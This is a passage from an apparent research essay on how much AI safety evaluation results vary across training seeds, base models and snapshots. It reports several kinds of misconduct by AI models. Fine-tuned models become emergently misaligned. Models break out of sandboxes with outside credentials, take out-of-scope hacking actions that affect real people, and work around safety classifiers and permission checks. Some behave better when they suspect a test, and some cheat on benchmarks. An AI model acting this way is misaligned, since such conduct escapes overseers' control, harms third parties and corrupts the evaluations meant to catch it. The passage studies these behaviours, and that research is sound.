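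Rounding has a much greater effect during training, where each step builds on the one before. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more with the original seed, so the starting weights and data order were the same. After safety training, the non-refusal rates of models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average. That is only slightly higher than the 0.814 they found for models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, and far below the 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run.

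## Emergent misalignment across fine-tuning seeds

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on thousands of examples of insecure code. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with several fine-tuning seeds and on many base models. ("Base model" here means whatever model the harmful fine-tuning started from, and most of these had already learned to follow instructions.)

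*Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that Betley's team also fine-tuned control models on secure code and on insecure code framed as educational. Neither control showed the effect, so the intent behind the code seemed to be the cause, rather than the code itself.

The educational control has held up less well in later studies. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gives misaligned answers if the question contains cues from the training prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both kinds of data. Between 1.8 and 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0 percent after training on the educational version.

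### Measuring the rate of misaligned answers

Most studies follow Betley's method. They ask the fine-tuned model open-ended questions many times at temperature 1, and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley's team found 20 percent on eight selected questions but 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and got 7.5 percent on the same eight questions, against 0.2 percent for the secure-code control. With about 800 answers, sampling error is about one percentage point, too small to explain the gap between 7.5 and 20 percent. The gap could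 come from the fine-tuning seed, a different judge, or a change in OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

Asking every fine-tuned copy the same questions makes it easier to tell seeds apart, because the only noise within each seed then comes from sampling the answers. With eight questions, 50 answers to each and an overall misalignment rate of 20 percent, the standard error from sampling is at most 2 points. Two seeds would have to differ by about 5.5 points before sampling became an unlikely explanation. With several seeds, researchers can estimate the variance due to fine-tuning by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the seeds' rates, much as Zhong and colleagues subtracted fine-tuning noise.

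Predicting the misalignment rate on new questions is much harder. One of Nadaf's models, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, gave 670 answers, of which 29.9 percent were misaligned. Those answers came from only 52 prompts. Treating the prompt as the unit of analysis gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 43 percent, compared with about 26 to 33 percent if all the answers were independent.

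Small evaluations can create apparent differences between runs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate changed during training. They looked for runs that were better aligned than others despite fitting the training data at least as well. The largest alignment gap they found between such runs shrank steadily as they enlarged the evaluation, so much of it was probably sampling noise.

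Testing with the standard questions can also miss misalignment in every seed. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless chat data and fine-tuned GPT-4o with three seeds per mixture. Even with 90 percent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Adding an instruction to format the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 25 percent. Testing more seeds on the standard questions alone would have made the models look reliably safe.

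### Two seeds for each base model

Schreiber and Goldstein published the most useful comparison of seeds. For each of two seeds, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on insecure code and one on secure code. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times. Another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code copy scored than the secure-code copy, for the eleven open models with results for both seeds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

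| Base model | Parameters (billions) | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
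| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Results vary much more between base models than between seeds of the same model. The standard deviation is about 1.2 points between base models, after correcting for noise in each model's average, and about 0.5 between seeds. The base model therefore accounts for roughly 84 percent of the variance in these results.

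Some of the 0.5 is sampling noise. Schreiber and Goldstein call three models inconsistent because the effect was significant with only one seed, but that doesn't show that the seeds differed. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance with the first seed (p = 0.051). For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply a standard error of about one point for each result, so a gap of 0.95 between seeds could easily come from sampling noise. The model's scores may be so imprecise because the analysis left out completions that turned into code.

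The seeds differ most clearly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the paper classes as unaffected. Fine-tuning on insecure code made the model slightly worse with one seed and slightly better with the other, and the two results are 2.8 standard errors apart.

Two seeds also give little information about how often fine-tuning makes a base model misaligned. If it did so in half of all runs, there would be a one in four chance that neither seed showed it. Both seeds would still show it about one time in 20 if the true rate were only 22 percent.

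The choice of training data can matter more than the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they tested became misaligned. The seed probably matters most when the data are barely strong enough to change a model's behaviour.

Researchers often study the effect in "model organisms", fairly small models that they deliberately make misaligned. Turner and colleagues made them from models of several families and sizes. Nadaf used three of these, all versions of the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Nadaf also fine-tuned that Qwen model with the published recipe, using three seeds. On average, 27.7 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with the 27.9 percent Nadaf measured for a published organism. The close match suggests that this recipe is fairly repeatable,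 although an average over three seeds could hide differences between them.

### When misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints during the 40 steps of fine-tuning. For each seed, they found the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code copy was not significantly worse than the secure-code copy. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a developer who used the first run to decide to stop at step 24 would have stopped too late in the second.

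The gap for Qwen3-235B may partly be noise. The effect was only about one point even at the end of training, so chance could easily shift the checkpoint at which it first became significant. The effect was much larger for DeepSeek-V3.1, which makes its onset easier to locate.

In the three models that showed a significant effect with only one seed, the last safe checkpoints came at steps 28, 32 and 36. Misalignment appeared so late that the other seed might also have produced it after slightly longer training. A seed can therefore affect whether a run ends up misaligned by changing how quickly misalignment develops, and not only whether it would ever develop.

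Misalignment doesn't always appear late in fine-tuning. Across Nadaf's three seeds trained on bad advice, the average misalignment rate was already 30.0 percent a quarter of the way through fine-tuning and slightly lower at the end. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found that medical advice caused misalignment much earlier than insecure code did.

Turner's team had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this turn could serve as a warning sign. They fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The turn appeared around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, and it didn't consistently track the model's behaviour. They did not compare seeds, so it remains unknown whether the turn comes at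 the same step in repeated runs.

### Other base models as a substitute for reruns

With no pretraining reruns available, it is tempting to treat the spread between base models as a stand-in. The largest comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets, using one seed each. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, on prompts outside the subject of the training data. If a behaviour's rate rises from r to r′, its score is

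$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1-r}$$

On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Most of the confidence intervals don't overlap, but Domingues and colleagues point out that they account only for uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Another fine-tuning seed could change the order of models with similar scores.

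These models differ in architecture, pretraining text, earlier safety training and seed, so they are not reruns of the same training process. Architecture can also affect which parts of a model are fine-tuned. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole network. In Qwen3.8-27B, LoRA left the parts that pass information between words untouched in 48 of 64 layers, which may be why the model barely changed. Ministral lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so its high score may partly reflect lost competence.

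Patterns across base models are hard to interpret for the same reason. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to insecure code (a correlation of 0.67), but that result depends mainly on the largest models, which come from only a few developers. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. Some of the models in these comparisons also aren't independent. DeepSeek built V3.1 from V3.1-Base, so those two rows of the table share a pretraining run.

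The spread between base models does give a loose ceiling. Let R be the training recipe, S the pretraining seed and Y the size of the misalignment effect, averaged over fine-tuning seeds. The variance between base models splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_R\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R]\big) + \mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{Var}_S(Y\mid R)\big]$$

Reruns would measure the last term, which can't be larger than the total. In Schreiber and Goldstein's data, the total is about 1.4 and the variance between fine-tuning seeds is about 0.3. The standard deviation between fine-tuning seeds could therefore be anywhere from about 40 to 100 percent of the standard deviation between complete reruns. This is a rough average over recipes, based on eleven models, and any single recipe could vary more.

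### The missing pretraining reruns

No published study appears to have applied the same harmful fine-tuning to several pretraining seeds of one model. The existing experiments show how reliably a particular base model becomes misaligned when fine-tuned on a particular dataset. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned with both fine-tuning seeds, but this doesn't show how many models pretrained with the same recipe would.

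The closest experiment is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the text about AI. One model saw extra stories about well-behaved AI systems, and another saw almost no text about AI. Before any later training, the models chose the misaligned action on 9 to 51 percent of test questions. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four gave misaligned answers at varying rates, and none did consistently better than the others. Because there was only one pretraining run for each version of the text, the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from that of the seed.

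Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, pretrained a much smaller model on an artificial language in which each task has an "aligned" and a "misaligned" answer. When they included more misaligned examples in pretraining, fine-tuning on a hard task spread misalignment more widely. They varied the data, not the seed, but pretraining a model this small repeatedly would take little compute.

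There is reason to expect the pretraining seed to matter. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded how base models represented the training prompts and 822 test prompts before any harmful fine-tuning. The closer a test prompt's representation was to that of the average training prompt, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning (the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73). If pretraining seeds change these distances, they could change which questions get harmful answers. In Yang and Park's city models, internal representations differed between seeds and affected what the models learned from fine-tuning.

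The Pythia reruns could provide a direct test, and van der Wal and colleagues suggest using them to study how well interventions on models work. The largest of these models have only 410 million parameters, so many of their answers might be too incoherent to count, and training on insecure code might have little effect. Bad medical advice would be better training data, and Schreiber and Goldstein's unfinished sentences would suit models that haven't learned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning each pretrained model several times would separate the variation due to pretraining seeds from the variation due to fine-tuning seeds. Even if the models from all ten pretraining seeds became misaligned, up to 26 percent of further reruns might not, at 95 percent confidence.

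## What developers report about the spread of a single frontier model

Outsiders can't retrain frontier models, the most capable current models, so they rely on developers and a few outside testers for information about how much these models vary. The main documents are system cards, in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.

Anthropic saved snapshots (its word for checkpoints) of Claude Mythos 5.1 at various points in training. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports results from the final snapshot unless it states otherwise. The card is more than 200 pages long, and its table of contents lists a section on consulting checkpoints, as part of an assessment of the model's welfare, but no section on repeating the pretraining or the post-training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

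OpenAI gives its models fixed tests, monitors them during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour, according to *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина. The fixed tests let OpenAI compare generations of models and check whether fixes worked. None of the three methods involves training the same model again. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网. This also compares different models rather than reruns of one.

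### Many trials of one model

The most common kind of spread in these assessments comes from repeated trials. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access enabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for this rate is about 11 to 35 percent, and a set of only three runs would have had about an even chance of including no such actions.

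AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated company network. The model broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would have a 5 percent chance of 12 successes in a row, so the result is strong evidence of a high success rate. The time it took varied much more, with the fastest run taking a little over five hours and the median run about 15.

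Anthropic's behavioural audits cover many more situations, with fewer repeats of each. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had 2,300 sessions on about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card. An average of two sessions per scenario is enough to estimate the sampling noise, because the rate at which two sessions disagree is twice the sampling variance, as with pairs of BERTs. If the two sessions disagreed in 10 percent of scenarios, the average sampling variance would be 0.05, and sampling would add a standard error of about half a percentage point to the overall rate.

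All these trials used a finished model, so they leave out the run-to-run spread.

### Why snapshots differ

Developers of frontier models often change the training after seeing how a snapshot behaves, so comparing snapshots may be a poorer substitute for comparing reruns than it looks. The checkpoints that Heineman and colleagues studied, by contrast, came from runs that followed a fixed plan.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is an early example. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that early versions would explain how to build explosives, make fentanyl or buy stolen identities when given a cleverly worded system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). Anthropic mostly suppressed this through several more rounds of training, and in the process discovered that it had accidentally left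 out a dataset meant to prevent such answers.

The omission was an accident, but changing the seed would not have revealed it, because ten reruns of the same faulty recipe would all have lacked the dataset. Most would probably have obeyed the harmful instructions. The difference between the early and later versions is therefore weak evidence about the run-to-run spread.

OpenAI made a similar correction to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Citing the system card, the blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that tests showed the models had become easier to trick, so OpenAI adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

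The change in a score between two snapshots has three parts:

$$Y_2 - Y_1 = \delta + L + e$$

Here δ is the average effect of what the developer did between the snapshots, L is the effect of chance during that stretch of training, and e is sampling error. Running more trials reduces e but does not separate δ from L.

Suppose a fix lowers the rate of harmful answers from 12 to 4 percent, and each rate has a standard error of half a point. If luck in the later training has a standard deviation of 3 points, the fix's average effect could be from about 2 to 14 points. Applying the fix four times to the earlier snapshot, with a new fine-tuning seed each time, would narrow the range to about 3 points either side of the estimate. Repeating the fix would take far less compute than pretraining again, although the result would apply only to that snapshot.

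### Sandbox rates for five models

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to limit what a model can reach. The model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The article also gives rates for four other Claude models, but not the number of attempts per scenario.

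The table compares each of the four with Mythos 5.2. The standard errors assume one attempt per scenario and 1,800 scenarios for every model. The fourth column assumes that all the scenarios are independent. The fifth assumes that they are variations on only 60 situations and that a model always behaves the same way within a situation. The last column gives the standard deviation between training runs at which luck alone would produce such a gap 5 percent of the time, if both recipes had the same average and the same roughly normal spread.

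| Model | Rate | Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors, 1,800 independent scenarios | Gap in standard errors, 60 situations | Run-to-run standard deviation needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 17.9 | 17 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 35.9 | 29 | 5.4 | 13 |

Sampling error could easily explain the gap with Opus 5.5, which amounts to three or four scenarios out of 1,800. Establishing a difference that small would take about 60,000 independent trials of each model. The gap with Sonnet 5.5 is probably real if the scenarios are mostly independent, but not if many of them are near-copies. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the gaps with Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 in either case.

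So Mythos 5.2 behaves differently from Mythos 5 in this test, but nobody has published the run-to-run spread needed to judge whether its recipe would reliably produce models that behave this well. In Chang and colleagues' much smaller models, the rate of non-refusal had a standard deviation of 3.4 points between training runs. If sandbox behaviour varied by the same amount, chance variation between runs could explain the gap with Sonnet 5.5 but not the other two large gaps.

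A spread of 13 points looks unlikely for a recipe that averages near 3 percent. It would require most runs to behave well and a few to go badly wrong, as the 410-million-parameter Pythia runs did on accuracy. The steady fall from 39 to 21 to 3.1 percent over three versions also suggests that deliberate changes caused most of the drop. But one model per version is too few to estimate how often the latest recipe would fail. If the three versions share a pretrained base, luck in pretraining can't explain the differences between them, and the comparison gives no information about how much spread pretraining causes.

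### When a model suspects a test

The rate may also be low because Mythos 5.2 recognises tests. Its outputs expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic says this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security.

AISI found the same tendency before the release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes how several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In one of AISI's tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of cases, according to 凤凰网.

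Anthropic's own, stricter measure counts only the audit transcripts in which the model's internal state links awareness of a test to a concrete choice, not those in which the model only considers that it may be in a test. By this measure, the figure is 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that even this measure doesn't show in which direction the behaviour changed, or by how much.

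*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a first, tentative answer from an outside experiment. peralice gave the model a task designed to tempt it to cheat, then added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The added line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 percent for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, so its good behaviour may be limited to tasks that look like traps.

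If recognition had reduced the sandbox rate by the same factor of about five, the rate without it would be 15 percent, still below the 21 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two tests are different enough that this is only a rough illustration. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better.

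Running the same scenarios again would not settle this, because each repeat contains the same cues. Changing the cues would help, and requires only one finished model. Rerunning the training would instead show whether other models from the same recipe would be equally suspicious.

### From a snapshot to the release

AISI measured the 96 percent on a pre-release version, and Anthropic may have changed the model before release in ways that affected this behaviour. Anthropic also found unusually frequent suspicion of testing, which is consistent with AISI's result, but the released model's exact percentage could be different.

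Other results carry over less well. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. The released version may be weaker because Anthropic limited its gains in some research skills during training. Testing a stronger version errs on the side of caution when deciding whether the released model is too capable. Testing an early version for behaviour doesn't reliably err on the side of caution, because later training can make a model better in one respect and worse in another.

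Testers also use different configurations. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards switched off, asking it to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts the model carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm. The model refused in 64 percent of all cases, so about 16 percent of all cases ended in an undetected escape. Both figures are compatible with the 3.1 percent in Anthropic's test, because AISI measured whether the model could escape when asked, while Anthropic measured whether it would do so on its own initiative.

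A developer could check how far a snapshot's results apply to the release by running a sample of the same tests on both. If the results match, the snapshot's other results become more credible. If they don't, the developer needs to repeat the most important tests on the release.

### The released model and the next one

Developers can fairly reply that they release a particular model, not a training recipe. If that model behaves well, the possibility that a rerun would have behaved worse does not harm its users. More varied prompts, more realistic tests and monitoring of actual use are more useful than a second training run for deciding whether to release it.

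Monitoring can also find behaviour that tests miss. During internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. It takes about 30,000 independent trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 completions, and retraining the model would not make it easier to find.

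But developers also make decisions about models that don't exist yet. METR found that Anthropic completed three training runs between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates the company's research, which applies when Anthropic observes or expects that acceleration. In a filing that thezvi quotes, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models.

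A forecast for the next model needs to allow for luck in its training run, which more thorough testing of the current model can't measure. The scatter of past models around a trend line partly reflects this luck, which moves some results above the line and others below. But the scatter also reflects deliberate changes to the recipe, so it can't show how much two runs of the next recipe would differ.

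The reply also doesn't cover claims that a training method works in general. Anthropic says limiting Mythos 5.2's research skills did not affect related abilities, such as writing code as an agent. Tests of Mythos 5.2 can show this for that model. Another developer who wants to copy the method needs to know whether it usually has this result, and finding out would take several training runs with the limits and several without.
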